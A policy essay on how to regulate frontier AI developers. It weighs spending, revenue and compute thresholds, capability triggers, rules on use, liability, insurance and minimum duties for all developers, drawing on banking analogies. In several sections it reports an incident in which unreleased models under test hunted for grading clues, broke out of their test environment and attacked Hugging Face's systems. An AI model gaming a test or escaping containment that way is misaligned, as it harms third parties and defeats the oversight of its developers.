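The sample law in the paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so the law would not cover a company that builds software to process insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and say legislators could use spending on computing instead, or combine the two measures. They expect the trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

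Ball told 80,000 Hours that research spending is a practical choice because large American companies already track it for tax deductions. The deductions also give them a reason to overstate their spending rather than hide it.

The paper openly uses the other two banking reasons to defend this trigger. A high threshold spares start-ups compliance burdens and so reduces the pressure towards a market of a few large firms. It also directs the government's scarce technical staff to where the paper says they are needed most. The paper puts the number of American companies at the frontier at perhaps five to ten, so a small agency could know each of them well.

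The argument about staff is the stronger of the two. The paper doesn't estimate what compliance would cost a start-up, and it doesn't propose a simpler duty like the one small banks take on in exchange for relief. The threshold is also high enough to exempt some serious developers. At the earlier estimate of $140 million in rented chips for a run of 10^26 operations, a company that spent money on nothing else could make seven such runs a year without reaching $1 billion. In practice it would make fewer, because it would also spend money on salaries and experiments.

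The FRONTIER Act now before Congress combines a compute threshold with a spending test. A draft of June 2026 had largely followed the states' definition of a large developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts spending on AI development and revenue over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties at each level:

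| Developers with a model above 10^26 | Size test over 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | A report with each new model, including risk assessments, and reports of serious incidents |
| Large | At least $1 billion of AI development spending and more than $50 million of revenue | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, reports on risks from internal use |
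| Very large | At least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A billion dollars over three years is a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, so the bill's middle level would reach smaller companies. Unlike California's law, the bill would make even the smallest frontier developers publish something about their risk assessments. But a laboratory that spends billions and has no revenue would have only the basic duties, because each level requires revenue as well as spending. The paper's trigger would cover that laboratory in full.

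In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defended the spending test by saying it lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape." This is the compliance-cost argument again, and it assumes that smaller innovators aren't building anything dangerous.

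### Evasion by splitting companies

A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Banking law has a test for whether companies are under common control, labour law has one for whether they operate as a single enterprise, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt to hide a frontier firm would also be obvious, because there are so few of them.

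This answer is convincing, and legislators have adopted it by adding affiliates' figures to the developer's own. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also counts spending regardless of how the company treats it for tax or accounting purposes, so reclassifying an expense would not help. But the bill's definition of an affiliate needs fixing. Read literally, it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary" and might miss a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Such definitions normally say "directly or indirectly", so this looks like a drafting error.

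Common-control tests are less useful when neither company controls the other. A laboratory that gets free computing from a minority shareholder may record little spending of its own. A company that modifies another firm's open-weight model isn't evading anything, because the two have no corporate connection to uncover.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another objection, that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. A law for the largest developers would not reach the companies that built those models. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate such models.

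They consider a second regime for the firms just behind the frontier, but doubt those firms would stay few for long. Limits on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between rival countries. They instead recommend investing heavily in resilience, so that critical infrastructure can withstand attacks, and using frontier models to help defend it.

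Ball told 80,000 Hours that resilience to biological attacks would have several layers. Companies that make DNA to order would screen their customers and the sequences requested. A terrorist could get round this by ordering short fragments from different suppliers, so governments would also monitor for new diseases, improve indoor air and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Ball accepted that any of these could fail. He also accepted that some people will build dangerous open models whatever the law says, but thought the surveillance needed to stop all of them would be worse.

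In the Federal Reserve's equation, resilience reduces the harm from a failure (LGD) but not its probability (PD). It also shifts costs from the developer to others, such as hospitals and taxpayers, who must pay to defend against a model that its developer had no duty to test. Bank regulation is supposed to correct this kind of externality.

The concession weakens only half of the argument. The largest developers will probably meet new dangers first, and some dangers, such as a very capable model deceiving its own developer, may remain limited to frontier models for a while. That justifies extra duties for the largest developers even if smaller firms become dangerous too. But leaving smaller developers without duties is justified only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive. The argument about scarce staff has the same limit, since concentrating on ten firms is efficient only if those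 firms pose most of the danger.

A size threshold could still give governments time to prepare. If large developers had to report dangerous capabilities as they found them, governments would have some warning before smaller developers could match them. The warning may be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. That is long enough for software companies to fix many flaws, but few governments could build a vaccine factory that quickly.

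### Ball's position in 2026

In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball still wanted to regulate the laboratory rather than the model. He repeated the arguments about internal use and company governance, and added that models may soon change daily or differ for every user, which would make "the model" an even less stable thing to regulate. He disclosed that he would next work for OpenAI and said the essay did not speak for it.

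The paper took no position on how strict the duties should be, but Ball's later essay calls for private auditors, licensed by the government, to check whether the leading laboratories follow their own safety plans. Ball argued that private bodies could pay technical experts more than government agencies can, and would free officials for work such as protecting infrastructure and preventing biological attacks. A proposal in Lawfare borrows another idea from finance, an industry body with legally binding rules, but the rules would cover all frontier developers.

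The essay proposes no duties for developers behind the frontier, but it makes the problem the paper conceded look more urgent. Ball wrote that a capability that needs huge computing resources today will need far less in six, twelve and eighteen months, and that this applies to Anthropic's Mythos model. He meant this as an argument against compute thresholds. But if a company can train a model like Mythos cheaply in eighteen months, it may not need to spend anywhere near $1 billion a year to do so.

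Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act as the most promising federal proposal so far, partly because it can adapt. He notes that it licenses private verifiers to judge the largest developers' safety frameworks instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. The size thresholds are much less adaptable. Under the U.S. House text, officials must review them at least every two years and consider more efficient algorithms and chips, but they may only raise them. If efficiency gains put dangerous models within reach of smaller companies, the thresholds would need to come down, and only Congress could lower them.

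## The case that size is the wrong measure

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks the duties in SB 53 should depend on risk, which he says revenue doesn't measure. In *More on SB 53*, written as the bill neared its final votes, he took the legislature's worry about powerful models at face value. He argued that if the danger lies in what a model can do, a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer "because a lean startup trained it".

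Chilson also objected to counting the whole company's revenue. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would take on the full set of duties if it trained a frontier model. He expected few to train one, because licensing a model and customising it is much cheaper. This objection therefore matters less in practice than the exemption for developers with little revenue.

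A threshold gives firms a reason to stay small, and it can also shift regulated work to exempt firms. Suppose a bank wants its own frontier model and pays an independent laboratory with $50 million of revenue to train it. Perhaps neither would have to publish a safety framework, though a court might decide that the act covers the bank because it "initiated" the training.

Chilson saw a practical case for the exemption, because compliance programmes are expensive and exempting small firms may stop the law from protecting incumbents. But he attributed the exemption to coalition-building by the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, and advised firms not to count on keeping it.

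Chilson's argument does not settle whether small developers should do more or large ones less. He thinks the risks are small and the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. Someone who thinks the risks are large could accept his point about the lean start-up and conclude that the start-up should write a safety framework too.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

A year earlier, California's governor had raised a similar objection about the size of models rather than companies. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

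Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it put strict standards on even the most basic tasks if a large model performed them.

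These complaints call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the law should base duties on what each model can do, but if the danger depends on the setting, it should base them on how people use the model. The message endorsed neither remedy and included no example of a dangerous small model.

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist noted the gap for specialised models in their 2023 summary of workshops on frontier regulation. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An advanced model of that kind might pose serious risks but has little in common with the general-purpose systems these laws describe. Lowering the revenue threshold in SB 53 would not bring such a model under the act, because the act covers only general-purpose models.

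Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 in 2025, which kept the compute threshold and added one for revenue. The later act mostly requires disclosure, so aiming it at the wrong developers does less harm. The worry about false security still applies, since the public may assume that a law on catastrophic risk covers every developer able to cause a catastrophe.

### What reasoning models changed

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that thresholds based on inputs, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations, become less reliable as developers improve models by means other than larger pretraining runs. While those runs drove progress, regulators could focus on the few companies able to pay for them, so the burden fell on firms that could bear it rather than on users. Caputo expects regulators to have to watch more actors in future.

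Some of those actors may not be developers. Whoever runs a reasoning model pays for the computing time it uses to reason, so a customer with a large computing budget might get stronger performance from a model than its developer did in testing.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said the 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. He said that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He added that the Hugging Face incident, in which models under test attacked another company's systems, had fallen outside regulation because of the threshold. This example is less certain than his general point, because OpenAI ran the test and McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

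### Duties triggered by capabilities

If inputs no longer reveal which models are dangerous, the obvious alternative is to test the models. Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposed a version of this in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* in August 2026. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to work with industry to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and to update the definition regularly.

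Maldonado argues that a fixed compute threshold covers too many harmless models and misses some capable ones. She cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was meant for a handful. Developers can also make small models that keep much of a large one's ability, through distillation or pruning (removing the less useful parts of a network). The projection may be too high, since McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. If they have overestimated other developers' computing too, the threshold will cover fewer harmless models than Maldonado fears, but it will also miss a larger number of capable ones.

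Maldonado has to settle an ambiguity in the word "frontier" that Toner and Fist pointed out. It can mean the most advanced models of the day or all models above some level of danger. She wants to keep the category to a relatively small number of models. But suppose a model in 2027 can help a novice make a biological weapon, and by 2029 a hundred models can. Most of them would fall outside the first definition, although they are as dangerous as the first one was. The second would cover all hundred, and many of their developers might be small by any measure.

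Timing is a harder problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that measures how much access to a model raises novices' success rate in a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Nobody can run this test before the model exists, so the developer would not know at the start of training whether the law applied. Duties to guard the model against theft, or to control its use inside the company, might come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies will probably arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to establish and may not yet be settled.

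The tests may not be good enough to serve as a legal trigger. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting them. This is a bigger problem for a law that tries to single out the leading models than for one that tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that passes a good test of weapon-making is dangerous however many others pass it.

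Regulators could instead use a figure that developers obtain during training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is useful in research but does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A legal trigger based only on loss would therefore not account for some of the gains that have made compute thresholds unreliable.

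A remaining objection is that developers would avoid looking for capabilities that bring them under the law. A legislature could require the tests or have a government body run them, but somebody would still have to decide which models to test before knowing what they can do. They would have to choose using something visible in advance, such as computing, spending or the number of users. A size measure would select developers for testing, and the results would determine their further duties. Developers above the threshold would not face every duty just for being large, though one below it could still escape notice.

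The European Union's AI Act comes close to this arrangement, since evidence about a model can overturn the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also change the compute threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

Officials could also judge each model without a published threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, states that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Officials with such discretion can respond to a small developer's dangerous model as readily as to a large developer's, but developers cannot prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen.

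### Rules on harmful use

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, prefers rules on harmful uses of AI to rules on developing models. It invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in sparing them duties. In the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, investing partner Guido Appenzeller describes seven-person companies where most people have doctorates in computer science, nobody has legal training, and writing an impact report would cause a serious delay. Rules on use would hold companies of every size responsible for harmful conduct and leave researchers free to experiment.

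Appenzeller calls any fixed compute threshold "a time bomb", because the best chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. Part of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic. But if chips improved that much again and rented for the same price, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $140,000, and the threshold would apply to hobbyists.

He also argues that start-ups often cannot calculate how much computing went into their models. Many begin with someone else's open-weight model, whose developer may not have published a figure and may have built on an earlier model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) partly answers this by recommending leaving out openly available resources, counting the larger models a developer uses for distillation, and accepting reasonable estimates. This approach would make the calculation much easier for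 a start-up, but it would also give a very low figure to a powerful model that a small firm made by slightly changing an open one.

If lawmakers insist on a threshold, a16z prefers revenue because it shows that a product has reached the market and that the company can probably pay for lawyers. The firm still complains that one company with few employees, which reached annualized sales of $500 million after about 15 months, would have to meet the same requirements as Google. Appenzeller also says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million and train a model that some people would consider frontier. a16z thinks such a team shows why a revenue exemption is needed, because the firm is concerned with the ability to comply. Chilson is concerned with danger, and he thinks the same team shows why the exemption makes no sense in a law about dangerous models.

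The incidents of summer 2026 show what rules on use can miss. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models looked for answers online and for clues to how the test was graded, instead of solving the challenges directly. They broke out of their closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring them. No customer had misused a product, because the models had not yet been released as one. Laws against breaking into computers already existed, but they had not made OpenAI's containment any stronger.

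Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that such escapes are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks. A rule on use could cover a developer's internal experiments, but it would then regulate how companies build and test models, which a16z wants to avoid.

Enforcement is difficult after release too. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected that if developers may build systems unsafely, restrictions on use cannot be enforced on users, let alone on the systems themselves. In arguing against limits on development, a16z points out that people can get powerful models from abroad and that "bad guys don't tend to follow rules". The same objection applies to rules on use. The threat of punishment may deter a company that wants to stay in business, but it will do little to stop someone planning a biological attack.

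Rules on use can also spread compliance work across many businesses. A law that only punishes fraud or hacking places little burden on honest users. HB 1709, the Texas bill that might have required an impact assessment for an online job advertisement, would have placed a heavier burden on businesses by making them assess their systems in advance. They would have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. The bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, so its duties still depended partly on company size, although it was meant to focus on use.

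### How long danger stays expensive

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with these critics that compute thresholds become outdated, and concede that models well behind the frontier might one day enable terrible attacks. They also accept that clearly dangerous capabilities in a model could trigger duties, if legislators drafted the rule cautiously. The Hugging Face incident, in turn, gives critics of size thresholds a reason to accept that the largest laboratories need some rules of their own.

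The two sides disagree about how long a dangerous capability remains confined to the companies that spend the most. If matching a leading model takes years and billions of dollars, a threshold based on research spending will cover nearly every developer that matters, and a simple rule is worth an occasional mistake near the threshold. If thirty people can match it within months, by copying a published method or changing a model they have downloaded, the same threshold will miss most of the dangerous developers. The answer may vary with the danger. Hacking ability can spread as fast as people can download a model, while someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory.

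## The case for minimum duties on every developer

The third view is that every developer should have some safety duties, though large firms may have more. Banking already works this way, since even the smallest bank must meet minimum standards. A legislature can take the same approach to AI when it doesn't know how fast dangerous capabilities will spread. The proposed minimum duties range from a registration form to independent tests throughout a model's development, so people who agree on the principle may want laws with very different costs.

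### California's recommendations of November 2026

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites as reasons AI agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. The Government Operations Agency consulted outside experts and the state's emergency office, and Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

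Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. They would also report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These measures go well beyond SB 53, under which large developers write their own safety frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what they disclose.

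The announcement does not make clear who the baseline standards would cover. It refers to standards for both "all AI developers" and "all AI companies". The second term would exclude a university laboratory that trains models, and the first might exclude a firm that sells software built on other people's models. The proposals include no size threshold or lighter version for small firms, so read literally, they would require a start-up with two employees to pass independent tests.

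Newsom's office may have meant something narrower. The same announcement describes the oversight as covering "powerful AI models". The executive order credits SB 53 with establishing "baseline requirements", but most of that act's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) explains the shutdown power using the examples of two of the largest developers refusing to contain their systems. Two of the experts who advised on the report, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, also had large developers in mind. In remarks collected in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Nelson criticised "Big Tech" and Reich criticised the lack of oversight at frontier developers.

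If "all" means every frontier developer as SB 53 defines the term, the new standards would apply regardless of revenue, but only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with a model that large and $400 million in revenue would face independent testing for the first time, while the developer of a smaller model would still have no duties. If "all" means everyone who trains a model, the standards would cover hobbyists. The legislature will have to choose, perhaps soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

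Minimum duties would also give the state information it now lacks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. But the act produces the least evidence about smaller companies, even though the legislature foresaw that their models may become dangerous.

### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

A developer has some reason to be careful even without safety regulation, because its victims might sue. How well this works for AI is in doubt. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps to fill, alongside incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. But even if victims could always prove their case, they could not collect more than the developer owns.

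Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call someone judgment-proof who cannot pay what a court awards. Such a person or firm has too little reason to prevent harm, because it will never bear the full cost. If a developer has assets A and a yearly probability p of causing harm H, then

expected damages the developer pays = p × (A or H, whichever is smaller)

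expected cost to society = p × H

Suppose a developer has $5 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. It can expect to pay at most 1 per cent of $5 million, or $50,000 a year. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is 200 times as much.

Now suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk. The safeguard is well worth the cost for society, which saves $5 million a year. But the developer saves only $25,000 in expected damages, so it is better off financially without the safeguard.

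A developer's assets and the rule of liability both affect this decision. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole risk of paying damages, not just half. The results for four developers that pose the same danger are:

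| Developer's assets | Expected damages without the safeguard | Buys it under strict liability? | Buys it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | No | No |
| $30 million | $300,000 | No | Yes |
| $100 million | $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

The safeguard becomes worthwhile once the developer has $40 million of assets under strict liability, or $20 million under negligence. A developer with less needs some reason beyond the threat of a lawsuit to take care.

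A rule that applies before any harm occurs can give a small developer a reason to buy the safeguard, because the penalty for breaking the rule can be small enough for the developer to pay. The smallest developer in the table saves $175,000 a year by skipping the safeguard, which is the safeguard's price minus the $25,000 reduction in expected damages. If inspectors catch half of those who skip it, any fine above $350,000 makes skipping it cost more on average than it saves. A company with $5 million can pay a fine of that size. Small firms may therefore need more regulation in advance than large ones, but a size threshold gives them less, and SB 53's fines do not apply to them.

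The argument is weaker if the owners have more to lose than the company's present assets. A start-up with $5 million in the bank may be worth $100 million to its founders and investors because of what it might earn later. If a disaster would destroy all of that value, halving the risk is worth $500,000 a year to them, and they should buy the safeguard even without regulation. Founders also care about their reputations, and many would be horrified to hurt anyone. But a start-up that will run out of money next month has very little left to protect.

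Size as the law measures it is also a poor guide to who can pay. A young laboratory with almost no revenue may have raised billions of dollars, which its victims could claim. Even large companies would be judgment-proof in the worst disasters. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a developer with $50 billion could pay only 5 per cent of the damage. Shavell's reasoning therefore also supports advance rules for large developers, although they have more reason than small ones to prevent harm of a few billion dollars.

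The calculation assumes that a developer with $5 million can do $1 billion of harm. If it could do at most $2 million of harm, it could pay for all of it, and the problem would not arise.

### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, so that a driver with few savings can still compensate an injured pedestrian. A legislature could similarly require small AI developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a model. The requirement would be necessary because, as Shavell pointed out, people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to insure against it. The developer in the example has only $5 million of its own to protect, but full cover would cost it at least $10 million a year and would mainly compensate strangers.

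Insurance could correct the incentive to take care as well as compensate victims. If the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place, the fair premium for full cover falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the developer would spend $200,000 on the safeguard to get the discount. The insurer becomes a kind of private inspector with its own money at stake.

But a company with $5 million cannot pay either premium. Requiring full cover would close it unless investors thought its work was worth the cost. Some economists would welcome that result because they think a business should not operate if its expected harm exceeds what anyone will pay for its products. This test is too harsh for a research group that gives its work away, because the public may benefit greatly without paying anything.

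Partial cover is more affordable. A policy that pays up to $50 million would cost about $500,000 a year at a fair price, or $250,000 with the safeguard. That saving is still larger than the safeguard's cost, so even limited insurance could persuade the developer to adopt it. But victims of a $1 billion disaster would recover only about 5 per cent of their losses, and the saving on premiums would not justify more expensive precautions that are still worthwhile for society.

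Insurers would have trouble setting the price because they have no long record of billion-dollar AI disasters, as they do of car crashes. If the risk in the example could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the fair premium for full cover could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. If insurers also cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they have to charge both the same. Compulsory insurance would then make matters worse, because a careless developer would no longer risk even its own $5 million.

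Insurers can become judgment-proof too, because a large enough disaster could exceed what they hold, especially if many of their customers' models had the same flaw. The Price-Anderson Act addresses this problem for nuclear power in the United States. Plant operators must buy private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds it, every operator must contribute to a shared fund. The Act also limits the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers bear any loss beyond the limit. The fund depends on each operator being able to pay a large sum after someone else's accident. A thousand small AI developers could not guarantee that, so the state would have to collect their contributions in advance or accept the catastrophic risk itself.

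### Start-ups and researchers

The obvious objection to duties for every developer is the burden on tiny start-ups like those a16z describes. A researcher who fine-tunes a model for a conference paper is also a developer in the ordinary sense. Independent testing at every stage could cost such developers more than their projects.

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the experts California consulted, proposed something much lighter with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly: a national register of advanced models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that developers would disclose a model's number of parameters, the computing and data that went into it, the sources of that data, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any standard or run any particular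 test, and the government would keep their disclosures confidential. Developers could face penalties for fraud or serious omissions. Hadfield says the register should ideally not be a major burden on developers, "large or small".

The register as first proposed would not have covered every developer, because its threshold was just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. The threshold was meant to mark the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the point where danger began, and it was expected to change. The register is still a useful model for minimum duties because registration does not depend on a company's revenue. To extend it to much smaller models, a legislature would have to simplify the form. Start-ups that build on someone else's model might name that model and describe their changes, instead of estimating the computing used to train it.

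Incident reporting is another light duty, since a developer has little to write until something goes wrong. SB 53 leaves reports about less powerful models voluntary (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025), and California could make them compulsory without also requiring a safety framework. But a developer can only report what it notices. OpenAI was not monitoring its models when they attacked Hugging Face, and a small firm may have no one to monitor its models.

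Shared testing services would help with the more expensive work. Suppose a good test of hacking ability costs $2 million to build and 100 developers use it. Each one's share would be $20,000, plus the cost of running the test, so a small developer should not have to build its own. California has begun to create a market for such services. Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system for certifying independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. Somebody would still have to pay for tests of models that earn nothing, and a public subsidy may be the only way to include academic researchers.

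These replies answer the complaint about cost better than they answer Shavell's judgment-proof argument. Through registration, the authorities learn that a developer exists and what it knows about its model, so they can decide whether to test the model and demand more. Registration does not make the developer with $5 million buy a $200,000 safeguard. Shavell's argument justifies actual precautions, which may be expensive for a dangerous model even when shared. Someone who accepts both that argument and the need to spare start-ups has to use the cheap duties to find the few small developers that should face costly ones.

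### Foreign developers and private individuals

A law that covers every developer may be enforceable only against some of them. California is unusually well placed to enforce one against the largest developers, since 32 of the top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the state's executive order. But small developers can be anywhere, and they can publish a model from one country for users in another.

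Hadfield would put a duty on buyers too. Employers already have to check that a new employee has the right to work, and banks have to check that a business is registered before opening an account. Commercial buyers of AI would likewise have to check that a model was on the register or face penalties. A foreign developer that wanted American business customers would then have a reason to register. If the government discovered a serious danger in a model, it could suspend the registration, and those customers would have to stop using the model. They might need an automatic check each time their software called the model.

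This would work well for a model that companies rent over the internet. It would do much less about an open-weight model from abroad, because a criminal who downloads one will not check the register. Hadfield leaves open whether even an honest business should have to check it before using a model only internally. California's proposed shutdown power has the same limit, since a company can switch off its own servers but not copies on other people's machines.

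To enforce duties on everybody, the state might also have to monitor what people do on their own computers, so some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about personal liberty applies to duties on hobbyists who train models. Putting a name and address on a government register is a small intrusion. But people who ignored the rule would run little risk of being caught unless the state did something like search private computers for unregistered models, which would be a large intrusion.

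Hadfield's proposal avoids most of this by applying only to developers who want to deploy a model in the country. Someone who experiments at home and shares nothing would not have to file anything. But the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either, so companies would need a separate duty to contain and monitor their internal tests. An individual could remain exempt until release, but to do much good, the duty would have to apply before they published the weights of a dangerous model.

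## Does the harm a developer can cause grow with its size?

In banking, good evidence supports the argument from harm. Trouble at a large bank hurts the economy more than trouble at several small banks with the same total deposits. Harm from AI is less closely tied to the size of the company. A fault in a product does more damage the more people use it, but a capable model can help a terrorist however many users its developer has.

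### Stress at large and small banks

*The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Lorenc and Zhang, 2018), a Federal Reserve staff paper, compares how stress at banks of different sizes affects economic growth. A bank counted as under stress if it failed or received help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits. The study measured size by total assets and used data starting in 1960, according to Central Banking's *Researchers explore impact of bank stress on the real economy*.

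Stress among the largest 1 per cent of banks reduced growth by a statistically significant amount. Among the largest 0.15 per cent, the effect was more than three times as big. In a country with 5,000 banks, the largest 1 per cent would be 50 banks and the largest 0.15 per cent would be seven or eight.

Federal Reserve staff illustrated the difference with $100 billion of deposits. If one bank holds all of it and gets into trouble, quarterly growth falls by about 107 per cent. If five banks hold $20 billion each and all get into trouble, growth falls by about 22 per cent. These are percentages of the growth rate, so an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would shrink very slightly in the first case and still grow by about 1.6 per cent in the second.

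The exact ratio should be treated with some caution, because recessions also cause banks to fail and part of the apparent damage may have come before the failures. Very large banks seldom fail, and when they do it is often in a general crisis, so there are few cases in which to separate the effects of the failure from those of the recession. Critics of a Federal Reserve rule that relied on this research said the research did not control well enough for other causes of recessions. They also objected to its measure of stress, the logarithm of deposits at failed banks. The Federal Reserve replied that using plain dollars would have let the failures of 2008 and 2009 dominate nearly six decades of data. That is a fair defence of the logarithm, but it doesn't settle whether bank failures caused the recessions or resulted from them.

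*Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong (2014), compares banks' characteristics in 2006 with how their shares did during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. The sample had 370 listed banks from 52 countries, each with at least $10 billion in assets. The average bank lost 45 per cent of its market value, and a bank five times larger than another lost about 7 percentage points more.

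Among banks with more than $50 billion in assets, size by itself no longer predicted losses, but capital did. A capital ratio 2.5 percentage points higher went with a return about 13 points higher. Some of the danger that people attribute to size therefore comes from how large banks behave, since they tend to hold less capital and rely more on funding that can disappear quickly.

A bank's own losses are only part of its danger to outsiders. To estimate the rest, Laeven and colleagues used a measure called SRISK, the amount of capital a bank would be short of if American financial shares fell by 40 per cent in six months:

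shortfall = capital the bank needs − capital it has left after the crash

On their simplest estimate, doubling a bank's assets adds about $3.7 billion to this shortfall, which averages $6 billion. Part of this increase follows from how the shortfall is calculated. If two banks have the same proportions of debt and capital and one is ten times larger, its shortfall in dollars is ten times larger. More informatively, missing capital, unstable funding and heavy trading all add more to SRISK when the bank is large.

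The paper's dollar figures for these effects are less reliable. Laeven and colleagues calculate that raising the capital ratio from 7 to 11 per cent would cut the shortfall by $14 billion at a bank with $100 billion of assets and by $7 billion at one with $10 billion. But if banks need capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, the larger bank needs only $8 billion in total and the smaller one $0.8 billion, so neither could be short by that much. They also attribute a $3 billion increase to five extra subsidiaries, but their coefficient gives that figure for five times as many subsidiaries. The direction of the results is still useful and agrees with the Federal Reserve's.

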